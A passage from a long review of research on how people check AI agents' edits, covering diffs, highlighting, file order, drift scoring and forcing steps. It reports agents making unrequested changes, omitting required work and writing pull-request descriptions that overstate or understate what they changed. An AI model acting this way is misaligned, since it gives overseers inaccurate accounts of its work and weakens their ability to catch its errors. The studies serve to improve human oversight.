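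The experiments also suggest marking changes within the text rather than listing them beside it. A separate list gives the manager something extra to monitor, as CHEX did for the busy students, and to match with the document. St. John and Smallman describe another simulation, in which people supervised a mission and had to catch up after interruptions. The participants did better when new messages appeared directly on the map than when they had to open them from a list. St. John and Smallman suggest that the extra clutter may be worthwhile when someone returns from an interruption, since catching up is then their main task. A manager opening this week's draft is in the same position. Someone doing other work while the agent is still writing would probably be better off without a notice of every edit.

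The percentages would probably be different in an office. The radar students knew that critical changes were coming and had eight every four minutes, while the manager may see only a few serious errors a year. The sessions with several tasks lasted two hours at most, so they cannot show whether people still notice coloured marks after months of harmless ones.

The simulations also had clear rules for what counted as a threat. In the experiment with several tasks, an aircraft was hostile if at least four of five pieces of information were threatening, and the student could look up all five on the same screen. By contrast, a manager who notices that "March" has become "May" in a draft still has to open the contract to find out which is right.

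## Studies of people reviewing AI edits

Researchers have also studied people reviewing edits that an AI made, or that the reviewers believed an AI had made. The studies described here show how people treat an agent's edits when the changes are marked. None of them isolates the effect of a diff, which would require giving two groups the same edits under the same conditions and showing only one group what had changed, but one comes fairly close.

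### Students reviewing an agent's code

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web-based variation on tic-tac-toe within 50 minutes. They randomly gave each student one of two assistants, both running on GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the student's three files and showed its edits as diffs for the student to accept or reject. The other was a chatbot that could not see the student's code and offered only short, generic snippets, so the student wrote most of the code.

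Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the game's requirements. All the students then answered 12 questions about their own code without seeing it, apart from snippets in some of the questions. Nobody had told them about the questions beforehand.

| Question | Correct, agent users | Correct, chatbot users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which of these names and elements are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
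| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What does this piece of code do? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 74% | 75% |

Agent users averaged about 67% across the four kinds of question, and chatbot users about 84%. The widest gap was in recognising their own code. Guessing would give 50%, so agent users did little better than chance on code they had submitted minutes earlier. This is a good argument for showing reviewers a baseline, since someone who can't tell their code from an equivalent version is unlikely to notice from memory that an agent has rewritten it.

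The question about what would happen if the code changed is the closest to a reviewer's job, and the groups did equally well on it. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the question may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent learn how the website behaves without learning the code. Either way, the overall gap in understanding may not mean an equal gap in the ability to judge an edit.

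The experiment compares reviewing code with writing it. Every student who used the agent could see diffs, so the results can't show whether these students would have understood even less without them. The researchers also did not count how many of the agent's mistakes each student caught.

### File by file or all at once

The students handled the agent's edits in different ways. Some sent another prompt without reviewing the edits, which accepted them automatically.

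| How students handled edits | Mean understanding score | Mean score on a skills quiz beforehand | Students who did this | Share of all review actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted automatically by sending another prompt | 61.5% | 60.3% | 6 | 5% |
| Rejected the edits or changed them by hand | 66.1% | 68.2% | 15 | 32% |
| Accepted all files at once | 66.4% | 66.9% | 20 | 49% |
| Accepted each file separately | 77.7% | 71.4% | 7 | 14% |

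Only 27 students used the agent, and many of them appear in more than one row. Among the agent users, those who accepted each file separately understood their code best, but they still scored below the chatbot users' average.

The students chose their own review habits, and those who went file by file had also done better on the skills quiz, so the results don't establish that software should make people approve each part of a diff separately. In the researchers' statistical model, each extra point on the quiz is associated with about half a point on the understanding score. The 11-point difference in skill between the top and bottom rows would therefore account for roughly 6 of the 16 points between their understanding scores.

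The association remained after Balepur and colleagues adjusted for quiz scores, but they call the analysis exploratory. The quiz covered web programming and did not measure how careful students were, and a careful student might both open each file and remember more of what was in it. Only seven students accepted files separately, so two or three unusual students could noticeably change the group's average.

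Reviewing edits file by file was also fairly coarse. *VibeJam* (Balepur, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the interface that the study adapted, in which reviewers accept or reject changes to one file or to the whole program. With three files, a student made at most three decisions about each set of edits, however many hunks it contained.

The interface also let students try out the website with the new edits before accepting them. Two students said they felt no need to review the changes because they could see the result. Trying out the result is a reasonable way to check a game, where a broken rule is soon obvious, but a manager can't check a contract date in a report that way. It also misses changes that work but nobody wanted. One student complained that the agent would "change somewhere unexpected or even destroy the original functions".

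Each student later had 20 minutes to add features to their game with only the chatbot to help, and the two groups did about equally well. According to the researchers' model, agent users gained about 18 points from starting with better code and lost about 20 from understanding it less. By analogy, a manager who has approved six of an agent's drafts may have a better report than they would have written but be less prepared to correct it.

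People also approve marked changes in prose without checking them closely. *TreeWriter* (2026) describes a writing tool that highlights an AI's changes and asks for confirmation before applying them. One participant said the highlighting saved time and effort, but many said they often accepted suggestions without inspecting them closely. These are participants' own accounts, and no comparison group used the tool without highlighting, so they show only that highlighting and a confirmation box do not reliably prevent passive approval.

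### Code labelled as AI-written

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers look harder at a passage when they are told an AI wrote it. An eye tracker recorded where 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations looked as they each reviewed four Python files, averaging 77 lines. In two of the files, one or two passages were labelled as written by a fictional AI tool.

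In fact, people had written all the code. The researchers rotated the labels so that some participants saw a given passage with a label and others saw it without one. Differences in code quality therefore can't explain the results.

Participants looked longer at labelled passages, especially complex ones. For a six-line passage that usually took about 15 seconds, the label added about 5 seconds, or a third. For a 25-line passage, it added 15 seconds, or 60%. Labels made almost no difference to the time spent on passages that people could read quickly.

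Khojah and colleagues also measured how far participants' eyes jumped between resting points. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest scanning. The label had no measurable effect on this distance, although many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. The researchers conclude that people spent more time on the labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly.

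That conclusion relies heavily on one measure, the length of eye jumps. Someone who reads a passage twice may make jumps of the same length as someone who reads it once, yet have checked it better. Khojah and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Chandrika and colleagues in which longer looks at faulty code were associated with finding more of the faults. Khojah and colleagues could have tested this, because they had planted faults in all four files. But they did not score how many faults participants found, and they told participants that they would not assess performance.

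Besides identifying who wrote the code, the label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the passage, and it came with highlighting. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review. Some of them switched back and forth between the prompt and the code to see whether the AI had followed its instructions, which takes time whoever wrote the code. Some of the extra seconds may therefore come from the prompt or the highlighting.

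Showing the prompt seems useful in its own right. A diff alone shows only that a contract date has changed. If the manager could also see that the request was "update the sales figures", the new date would stand out as an unrequested change.

Twelve participants also said they applied different criteria to the labelled code. Those who trusted AI more tended to check style and consistency, while those who trusted it less tended to check the logic. One test manager expected AI to make fewer logical errors than people and so concentrated on quality. A reviewer with the same focus could spend longer on the manager's report and still accept the wrong date because the sentence is well written.

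This study provides no direct evidence about diffs. Every file was new, so a diff would have marked every line as added. The labels also marked a few passages among many that looked human-written. In a report that an agent updates every week, the agent makes nearly all the changes, so labeling them all would not make any stand out.

### Diffs of a program's structure

An architecture-level diff shows changes to a program's structure, such as two parts that now depend on each other. Such changes can be hard to notice in a line diff of 400 changed lines across nine files. *Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that maps a program after each round of edits by an agent. Boxes represent parts of the program, and arrows show how data and requests pass between them. Colours mark the boxes and arrows that were added, changed or removed since the previous map, and a summary counts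 them. Developers can start with the whole system and open a box to see what it contains.

Twelve developers used Rasoi for a week on their own projects, and several noticed things they had not expected:

- One had asked an agent to make an Android accessibility service "more robust". The summary showed "-1", and the developer, who did not remember removing anything, realised that the agent had deleted a short sound that warned users.
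- Another had asked for a web app to be split into modules. The map showed no new parts at any level, which made the developer suspicious before they had even run the code. When they did run it, it was broken.
- A third was extending a program that trains and tests a machine learning model. The map revealed that the agent had not updated the loading and evaluation scripts, which explained why training seemed to work but the test results had barely improved.

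A line diff can't show changes the agent should have made but didn't, such as the missing modules and the neglected scripts. The developers noticed these omissions because they knew what they had asked for and the map was small enough to make gaps visible. A line diff of the attempt to split up the web app might have been long and looked like progress.

The deleted sound is weaker evidence for the map, because an ordinary diff would also have shown the deleted lines. The developer had evidently missed the deletion, but the study does not establish whether they had looked at a line diff first. It therefore shows that a count of one removal was enough to reveal the change, but not that the line diff hid it.

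The study had no control group, and every developer had a different project. Sahni and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate Rasoi's value from that of ordinary diffs, summaries by the agent, or a map that doesn't mark changes. They also had no list of the changes developers should have noticed, so nobody knows how many they missed. Ten of the 12 developers said the tool made them more confident in their own understanding of the program, while only two said it made them trust the agent more. This is healthier than the reverse, but confidence is a poor measure of whether developers noticed the changes, since people in the change blindness experiments were confident too.

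Rasoi's maps also have a weakness that ordinary diffs don't, because they rely on the coding agent to read the program and describe its structure. If the agent has misunderstood how two parts connect, its map may repeat the mistake. The agent could also describe the same code differently on two occasions, and the comparison would then show a change that never happened. Rasoi gives each part a stable identifier, which should make such false changes less common, but the study did not measure how accurate the maps were.

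Eight of the 12 developers said the map was most useful at specific moments, mainly after a large edit or when debugging had failed. Most did not want it in view all the time. This fits the radar experiments, in which a log of changes did not help people who were busy with other tasks.

### Suggested edits with warnings and source checks

InkSync, an experimental text editor, shows an AI's suggestions inside the document. It strikes out the old words and colours the new ones, and the writer can accept or dismiss each suggestion. Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023) tested it with GPT-4 in *Beyond the Chat*. In their two experiments, office workers adapted sales emails for an imaginary travel agency.

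The first experiment, with 52 people, comes closest to testing different ways of displaying AI edits. In one version of the editor, the chatbot suggested changes in a chat window, and writers had to work them into the email themselves. In another, the chatbot put marked edits directly into the email. The researchers then looked for factual errors, such as a recommendation to swim at the Iguazu Falls, where swimming is forbidden.

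| | Suggestions in the chat window | Marked edits in the email |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emails | 29 | 30 |
| Major factual errors | 5 | 5 |
| Minor factual errors | 6 | 15 |
| Average number of personalised recommendations | 4.3 | 5.5 |

Emails with marked edits had no fewer major errors than emails without them, and more than twice as many minor errors. Laban and colleagues do not report whether chance could explain the difference in minor errors. Emails with marked edits also contained about a quarter more recommendations, which left more room for error, but this explains only part of the difference.

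Convenience may account for some of the rest. Writers could accept a marked edit with a click, but they had to copy or retype a suggestion from the chat window, so they probably read at least some of it. The error counts are incomplete, because the researchers checked only for possible errors that GPT-4 had listed. Still, the results don't support the idea that marking an AI's edits is enough to keep mistakes out.

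### What reduced the errors

The second experiment, with 35 people, tested extra help with checking facts. The researchers had GPT-4 introduce subtle errors in every other reply. Participants first edited an email with marked edits as the only aid. In another task, they also saw a warning on any edit that added new information, and a button that suggested web searches to check it. Finally, they audited an email from one of the earlier editing sessions. The audit screen highlighted all the AI-generated text, and the researchers told participants to check every highlighted passage.

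| Help available | False edits that people rejected or flagged |
| --- | --- |
| Marked edits | 23.4% |
| Marked edits, warnings and suggested searches | 43.5% |
| Marked edits, warnings and suggested searches, then an audit | 73% |

The last figure is about three times the first. The marked edits can't explain the increase, because all three conditions had them. It came from some combination of the warnings, the searches, the second look, the extra five minutes and the explicit instruction to check everything, and the experiment can't fully separate their effects. Participants also seem to have done the tasks in a fixed order, so by the second task they may have learned that the AI made things up.

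The paper's introduction overstates one result when it says the checking procedure reduced the number of false edits that people accepted by 44%. People rejected 43.5% of the false edits, but the number they accepted fell by about a quarter, from 2.3 to 1.7 per email. The audit seems to have contributed more than the warnings and searches did, because auditors flagged about half of the 56.5% of false edits that remained after those steps.

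Even with every change marked, people caught only 23.4% of the false ones, which is the most relevant figure for anyone relying on a diff. The researchers chose emails about Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia because participants were unlikely to know those countries well. A false claim therefore looked much like a true one, and people who missed it weren't necessarily careless. The manager who sees "March" become "May" has the same difficulty, and a link from the changed sentence to the contract would help, as the suggested searches did.

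However, participants spent an average of 44 seconds on each source check. If the manager's diff contained ten changed facts and each took that long, checking them would take more than seven minutes, nearly as long as the eight minutes needed to read the whole 2,000-word report. The diff would no longer save the manager much time, but it would still be worth having because checking the facts catches errors that reading the report would not.

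### The missing experiment

Searches of computer science preprints from 2025 onwards turned up no experiment that directly tests whether diffs help people catch errors in AI revisions. Such an experiment would give reviewers the same revisions, randomly assign each person to see the full new draft, a diff, or both, and count how many known errors each group caught. One may exist in another field's journals, but for now the claim that diffs help rests on indirect evidence.

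*StagedWorkspace* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind on AI agents, which edited files in 57 office-type tasks. All the agents had the same tools and records, but only some could view a diff of their own edits before submitting. Scores were higher with the diff for all three models, by 2.5, 3.8 and 8.5 percentage points, equivalent to between one and five extra tasks out of 57. The design isolates the effect of the diff, but the agents were checking their own work against their own intentions. They also weren't repeating the review every week, so the result provides little evidence about how a manager would review edits in week six, when fatigue may have set in.

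Researchers running an experiment with people would need to plant errors in changed text, where a diff should help most, and in unchanged sentences, where it could hurt. They would also need to include omissions, which neither display shows. An overall detection rate would mostly reflect how many errors of each kind they had planted. They would also need to count false alarms and record how long people took.

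The group with both displays matters because reviewers with more information don't always do better. They might use the diff to find changes and the full draft to judge them, or they might read only the diff, in which case the full draft would add nothing.

The experiment would have to be larger than most of those described here. If each reviewer sees one planted error, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

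n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the detection rates in the two groups being compared. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If readers of the full draft catch 40% of errors and readers of the diff catch 60%, n is about 94, or 282 people for all three groups.

Planting more errors per person reduces that number. With four errors each, and a modest correlation of 0.2 between one person's results, about 38 people per group would be enough. Balepur and colleagues had 27. But four errors in a short session would make errors common, and people miss more of them when they are rare. If only one draft in 20 contained an error, each reviewer would have to read about 20 drafts to provide one result.

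Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers dealt with this by hiding one dangerous command among each person's ordinary prompts, and a test of diffs could do the same with drafts. A company whose staff already approve agents' drafts every week could also run the test during normal work. It could randomly vary which display each person sees, plant an occasional error, and remove any that reviewers miss before the draft goes out. This would take months, but it would show whether any advantage of the diff lasts once people are used to it.

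## How size, order and summaries direct the reviewer's attention

A diff helps the manager only if they read it, and a long diff gives them the same reasons to stop as a long report. If the agent rewrites half of the 2,000-word report, the diff contains about 2,000 marked words, as many as the report itself. After a few paragraphs of pointless rewording, the manager will start skipping and may miss the altered contract date.

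### Why large changes are harder to review

Studies of code review have mostly found that large changes get worse reviews. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) reports that reviewers in a study by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli performed significantly better on small changes.

AI reviewers also struggle with large changes, so boredom can't be the whole explanation. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 1,000 pull requests from public projects, each with a bug that people had found and fixed at the time or later. The agents were less likely to find the bug if the pull request was large or mixed different kinds of change. A large change gives any reviewer more places to look for a fault and more parts to connect.

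Projects also merge agents' larger pull requests less often. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) therefore advises maintainers to give agents narrow tasks. The lower merge rate doesn't show that reviewers missed more errors, since rejecting a large change may be right. But a narrow request is probably the manager's easiest way to get a short diff. "Update the sales figures" calls for less rewriting than "improve the report".

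The number of changed lines only partly measures the size of a change. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) suggests also counting the files a pull request touches and the commits it contains. In the manager's report, ten changed words in ten different sections could take longer to check than a new 100-word paragraph, because the reviewer has to read the context around each word. Tools that recognise moved code can shorten the display, but the reviewer still has to judge every real change.

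### Splitting a mixed change

Di Biase and colleagues tested a seemingly obvious remedy, which is to divide a large change into smaller ones that each have a single purpose. Twelve professional developers and 16 graduate students reviewed the same two changes to a small Java game, about 100 lines in seven files. One change gave an enemy new behaviour, and the other reorganised existing code. Half the participants received both changes in one pull request, and the other half received them in two. The researchers had planted three faults.

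| | One mixed pull request | Two separate pull requests | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted faults found, out of 42 | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes | 0.66 |

(Each group had 14 people and three faults to find, hence 42.)

Splitting the change reduced false alarms, where reviewers report a problem that isn't there, but it did not help them find more faults, work faster or understand the purpose of the changes better. Reviewers with separate pull requests opened more of the related code, which the researchers think made them more accurate. But there were only seven false alarms in all, and the researchers chose not to adjust for testing several outcomes. A standard correction for the three kinds of comment would raise the p-value from 0.03 to 0.09.

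The experiment was also a weak test of splitting changes, because a 100-line change is unlikely to overwhelm anyone, and with 14 people in each group only a large difference would have shown up. In an earlier study by Tao and Kim, students did better on review tasks when the changes were separated, and they took about the same time. Splitting may help more when the original diff is very long, but these studies did not test that.

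The agent could show the manager new figures in one set of changes and rewording in another. An altered date would then stand out among the rewording, where no date should change. But if each set needed its own approval, the manager would get more frequent and more trivial requests, which encourage habituation. A single review with the changes grouped under headings seems better. The agent might put a change in the wrong group, but a simple program could check that the rewording contains no altered numbers or dates.

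### Files at the end of the list

A reviewer's attention also depends on where a change appears in the diff. Most code review tools, including GitHub's, list changed files in alphabetical order, and reviewers tend to start at the top.

For *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) collected 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects. Only 26,685 of them (12%) had any comments from people. In pull requests with up to ten files, the first files received the most comments, and the number fell towards the end of the list. The correlation was modest (−0.20) but very unlikely to be due to chance. It remained after the researchers allowed for the number of changed lines, the number of people commenting, and whether a file contained tests. Test files tend to come late in alphabetical order and attract few comments.

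Some of the decline could come from reviewers who see the same mistake in several files and comment only on the first. The researchers checked 100 pull requests by hand and found such comments in eight, so this probably explains only a small part of the decline. Comments also don't show how many errors reviewers missed, so the researchers ran an experiment.

Researchers asked 106 people, 72 of whom said they were software developers, to review a change to five short files. The first and last files each contained a fault, and the researchers randomly varied which fault came first. None of the participants knew about the faults beforehand.

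One fault was in a discount rule. According to the documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get 10% off, but the code left out level 2. The other was in a list of shipping rates by country. The UK entry lacked a "break", the instruction that stops the program from continuing to the next entry, so the program applied both the UK rate and the default rate.

| Fault | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
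| --- | --- | --- |
| Discount rule | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

For the discount rule, 34 people found the fault and 22 didn't when the file came first. When it came last, 18 found it and 32 didn't. The odds of finding the fault, which are the number who found it divided by the number who didn't, fell by 64%, from about 1.55 to about 0.56. The share of people who found it fell less steeply, from 61% to 36%.

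File position had no significant effect on whether reviewers found the missing break (p = 0.35), probably because they can recognise it as a departure from a familiar pattern without understanding what the program is for. One participant always looks for it, having made the same mistake before. To find the discount fault, a reviewer had to read the documentation, work out what the code did and notice that the two did not match. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that people have less capacity for this kind of work by the last file, but they did not test this explanation.

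As with the other fault, more people found the missing break when it came first. The results are compatible with anything from a 10-point disadvantage to a 28-point advantage for the first position, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect of position. The difference between the two faults' results could also be due to chance.

The first file was on participants' screens for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Yet when asked, about three quarters of participants said a file's position had not affected their chances of finding the faults, which suggests that reviewers are poor judges of when their attention fades.

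The manager's wrong contract date resembles the discount fault, because reviewers can spot it only by comparing it with another document. They would therefore be most likely to miss it near the end of a diff. Software could show changed dates, amounts and commitments first, whichever section they come from. But something still has to come last, and only 26 of the 106 participants found both faults, so improving the order mostly changes which errors people miss.

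### Comparing a change with the request

Putting the important changes first requires a judgment about which ones are important. In July 2026, researchers at Meta described ARCTIC, a system that uses language models to make that judgment for code written by agents. Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review to Code Critique*, explain its four main steps:

1. **Infer the intent.** A model reads the developer's conversation with the agent, the title and description of the change, and any linked plans or tasks. It does not see the code. It lists what the developer wanted to achieve, such as stopping an application from hanging when an outside service fails to respond.
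2. **Summarise the change independently.** An agent reads the code diff without the conversation or the description and lists what changed, such as a new five-second timeout.
3. **Score the mismatch.** A model compares the two lists and gives a "drift" score from 0 (everything matches) to 100 (the change does nothing the developer wanted). Unmet requests raise the score, as do unrequested changes that the model considers risky or clearly out of scope.
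4. **Rank regions for inspection.** A component called Spotlight proposes parts of the diff that need a person's attention. A second pass discards weak candidates, and Spotlight shows the few most serious ones that remain.

Suppose the manager had asked the agent only to update the sales figures. The second step should list the new contract date, which the manager did not request, so the drift score should rise. But ARCTIC does not penalise unrequested changes that it classifies as beneficial, so the score could stay low if the model classified the new date as a correction.

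The researchers compared the drift scores with people's ratings of 118 changes, which used five bands from perfect alignment to major drift. The model matched people's ratings 64% of the time. It was good at recognising changes that matched the request closely or hardly at all, but it correctly placed only about a third of those that people rated as moderate or significant drift. A reviewer could reasonably treat a very high score as a warning, but could learn little from a middling one.

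Developers may correct more of the mismatch when they can see the score. The researchers examined 193 pairs of consecutive versions in which the first had noticeable drift and the developer's goal stayed the same. The score fell by 11.82 points on average. It fell by roughly 15 points for developers who had seen it and 9 for those who had not, a difference of 5.76 points.

The evidence for this effect is borderline. The reported p-value of 0.026 comes from a one-sided test, which only detects an effect in the expected direction, and a two-sided test would give about 0.05. A second test, which is less sensitive to extreme values, gave 0.063. Developers also selected their own groups, because they saw the score only if they used a new interface. Those who chose it may have been more careful or had easier changes to fix.

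The outcome is also the model's own score, and the comparison did not measure faults in the code. A developer who sees that an unrequested change has raised the score can lower it by removing the change. This is useful if the change was unwanted, but it doesn't mean the code has fewer faults.

### Reading only the highlighted regions

Spotlight doesn't pick out the faulty parts of a diff reliably enough for reviewers to skip the rest. Maddila and colleagues tested it on 208 diffs in which human reviewers had found real problems. In 9.8% of these diffs, at least one of Spotlight's top five findings pointed to the location of a real defect, compared with 3.0% for Meta's older AI reviewer.

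Spotlight was about three times as good as the older tool, but someone who read only its top five regions would have looked in the wrong places about nine times out of ten. The test may slightly underrate Spotlight because it counts only problems that human reviewers had mentioned. Some of Spotlight's other findings may have been real, but they wouldn't help a reviewer who needed to see the known defect.

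Highlighting also discourages people from looking elsewhere. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews of small programs with planted problems. The developers worked alone in a third of the reviews, and in another third they started from a review by ChatGPT, which had found 42% of the planted problems on average. In the rest, they started from a list of every planted problem, which the researchers had written but presented as AI-generated.

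Developers who started from ChatGPT's review found a median of 50% of the planted problems, the same as those who worked alone. They reported more problems overall, but the extra ones were mostly minor, and they saved no time. They also tended to stay near the places ChatGPT had mentioned, commenting on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for developers who worked alone. Developers given a complete list of the planted problems usually reported all of them, so reviewers found about as many planted problems as their starting list contained.

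These lists have improved quickly. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the best agent, running on Claude Opus 5, identified the known bug in its top five comments in 71.9% of pull requests. Opus 4.6 scored 47.7% about five months earlier. Spotlight used the older Opus 4.5, read only the diff and limited surrounding material, and had to point to the right location. The two tests also used different code, so the 9.8% does not show the limit of what AI reviewers can do.

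The agent's 72% detection rate is higher than people achieved in most of the experiments described so far, which makes it worth using, but more than a quarter of the bugs still fall outside the regions it highlights. It also detected a smaller share of the bugs that human reviewers had originally missed (64.2%) than of those they had caught (79.6%), so its misses partly overlap with theirs. On two large private codebases, where bugs more often depended on knowledge of the project, its performance fell by up to 25.5%.

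Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the reviewer has submitted their own comments. This keeps the reviewer's search independent, if the reviewer does search. It is probably better to show the highlighted regions first to a manager who would otherwise glance at the headline figures and approve, as long as the rest of the diff stays visible.

### Letting authors approve their own changes

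ARCTIC's scores can also determine whether a second person reviews a change. When drift is low and Spotlight highlights nothing, the developer who ran the agent can confirm that the change is correct and merge it without waiting for a colleague's review.

This relies heavily on the absence of a flag from Spotlight. Spotlight flagged only 58% of the diffs with known problems and, judging from the published scores, about 38% of those without. The drift score may stop some of the changes that Spotlight misses, but a fault in code that does exactly what the developer requested may not cause any drift.

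Maddila and colleagues report that nobody has attributed a defect to a change approved in this way. But developers later reverted, or undid, 0.33% of these changes, compared with 0.17% of standard ones. The researchers consider the higher rate acceptable for an early version of the system.

They don't give the number of self-reviewed changes behind the 0.33%, which could be as little as one revert in 300, so the difference may be due to chance. Developers also revert changes for reasons other than defects, but a defect is attributed to a change only after someone notices it and traces it back, which can take months. Changes that pass an automatic screen ought to be safer than average, so the doubled revert rate is a bad sign if it is real. Neither figure is good evidence that skipping the colleague's review is safe.

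### What reviewers ask for

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, October 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners about pull requests written largely by AI. Their other paper, *Plausible Is Not Enough*, also had 239 respondents, probably the same people, so the two should not count as independent evidence.

Before starting a detailed review, 66.5% of respondents wanted an AI-written pull request to pass its automatic tests, and 56.9% wanted a clear description of its purpose. About 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Only 19% said they applied the same criteria no matter who wrote the code.

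The most common reason for postponing or skipping a review was a vague or generic AI-written description (64.9%). About half the respondents would put off a very large pull request that had not been split up, and the same share would put off one that changed the program's behaviour without adding tests.

Respondents often wanted more than passing tests before accepting a pull request. Without further explanation, 52% would probably accept a human-written pull request that claimed to reorganise code without changing its behaviour, but only 20% would accept an AI-written one. The question about AI always came second and put more emphasis on human explanation, so the gap probably overstates the effect of authorship.

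Of the 171 people who proposed a usable rule for their team, a third wanted evidence suited to the type of change. One person would require database changes to come with instructions for undoing them. Another 14% wanted rules to keep AI-generated diffs focused, for example by dividing a change into stages.

The researchers use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls to reviewers when a change arrives without its reasons, its tests or a person responsible for it. For example, an agent can change a date in seconds, but if it gives no source, the manager has to find the contract. The survey records what reviewers say they want but doesn't test whether providing it helps them catch more errors.

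### Why a summary cannot replace the diff

A clear description may persuade someone to start reviewing, but it can be wrong. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents and flagged 406 (1.7%) as having descriptions that matched the code poorly. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

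The 1.7% is a rough estimate from a formula that checks whether the description's length, the file types it mentions and its wording fit the change. When tested against people's judgments of 600 pull requests, the formula caught only 55% of the clear mismatches, and about a quarter of its flags were false alarms. It could not detect one wrong date in an otherwise accurate description.

The researchers also manually classified 432 pull requests with partial or serious mismatches. In 45.4%, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made, and in 22.0% it understated what the agent had done. The understated descriptions are more dangerous because a reviewer who looks for a claimed change will find it missing, but has no reason to look for a change the description omits.

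*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* reports a more reassuring result. On one automatic measure of similarity in meaning between descriptions and diffs, agents' descriptions scored 0.94 and people's scored 0.93. This means agents' descriptions are usually about the right subject. But a high average can't show that a description mentions every important change, so the result is compatible with the omissions that Gong and colleagues found.

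An agent's summary is likely to repeat the agent's mistakes. If the agent changes other text by mistake, its summary may still say that it changed only the sales figures. Some agents may also assemble their descriptions from notes on individual commits, which can mention work that a later commit undid. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* advises builders to move beyond this practice.

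A separate model that reads only the diff, as in ARCTIC's second step, can't repeat the agent's claims because it isn't given them. This matters because Yang and colleagues found cases in which AI reviewers relied on misleading descriptions of the code. Reviewers can then look at the places where the separate model's summary disagrees with the agent's. Even if the summaries agree, both may have missed the same thing, especially when similar models wrote them.

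Even an accurate independent summary leaves things out, as these possible descriptions of the manager's sixth report illustrate:

| Source | What the manager reads |
| --- | --- |
| The agent's summary | Updated the sales figures and refreshed the section on suppliers. |
| An independent summary | Changed 12 sales figures, reworded a paragraph on suppliers and updated a contract date. |
| The diff | The contract with Hale ends in ~~March~~ **May** and renews automatically. |

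The first summary is accurate but obscures the change. The second mentions a date but omits which contract it belongs to and what the date used to be. A longer summary could include those details, but recording every change this precisely would make it about as long as the diff. The model therefore has to leave some details out, and the manager can't judge those omissions without seeing the changes.

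A diff against the right baseline includes every altered word, including any that a model would leave out of a summary. The summary is more useful as a guide to the diff. Software could link each item in the agent's summary to the hunks it describes and put any unlinked hunks at the top. The new contract date would then come first because the agent didn't mention it. A separate model should make the links, since the agent could link the date to "refreshed the section on suppliers" and so move it down the list.

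## Requiring a response before approval

Even if the new contract date comes first in the diff, the manager can scroll past it and click "Approve". A forcing step is an action the interface requires before approval, meant to make the reviewer think. For example, the manager might have to accept or reject each change, retype the new date or answer a question about it. Each step takes time, and people can learn to do most of them without thinking.

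### Accepting or rejecting each hunk

Software can keep the "Approve" button disabled until the reviewer has accepted or rejected every hunk. Reviewing 40 hunks at five seconds each takes a little over three minutes. This requirement puts every change on the screen and lets the manager reject the new contract date without rejecting the whole report.

Requiring a response does not ensure that reviewers judge the changes. Office workers using the InkSync editor could accept or dismiss each marked edit, and with no other help they rejected only 23.4% of the false ones. The students who accepted an agent's edits file by file understood their code best, but they had chosen to work that way. None of the studies described here compares requiring a decision on each hunk with requiring a single approval.

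Repeated clicks also become a habit. In *Making & Breaking Interface Habits*, people chose between options in a task that resembled answering dialog boxes. They became faster and more accurate over 80 trials in the lab, and faster over 22 days of everyday use. At 40 hunks a week, the manager would reach 80 clicks by the end of the second week, nearly all of them on "Accept".

### Interacting with the changed words

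Experiments on security warnings suggest a way to slow this habit. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues had people repeatedly dismiss the same pop-up, for two and a half minutes in most conditions. One line in the pop-up showed a useless count of how many they had dismissed so far. Then that line changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early.

Only 14% of people who saw a plain pop-up followed its instruction the first time it appeared. Printing the instruction in high-contrast colours made almost no difference (15%), which is discouraging for diffs that rely on colour. But 58% followed it when they had to move the mouse across it before they could press "Yes", and 73% did when they had to retype it. Some of them may have tried "No" only because the "Yes" button annoyed them.

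Retyping words does not guarantee that a person takes them in. In another of the team's experiments, a fake dialog offered software from "Miicr0s0ft". Of 96 people who had to retype the publisher's name before installing, 31 installed the software. Eight of them could not pick the name from a list afterwards, while the other 23 could but had installed the software anyway. With the plain dialog, a much larger share installed the software (53 of 87 people), and 44 of them could not identify the publisher.

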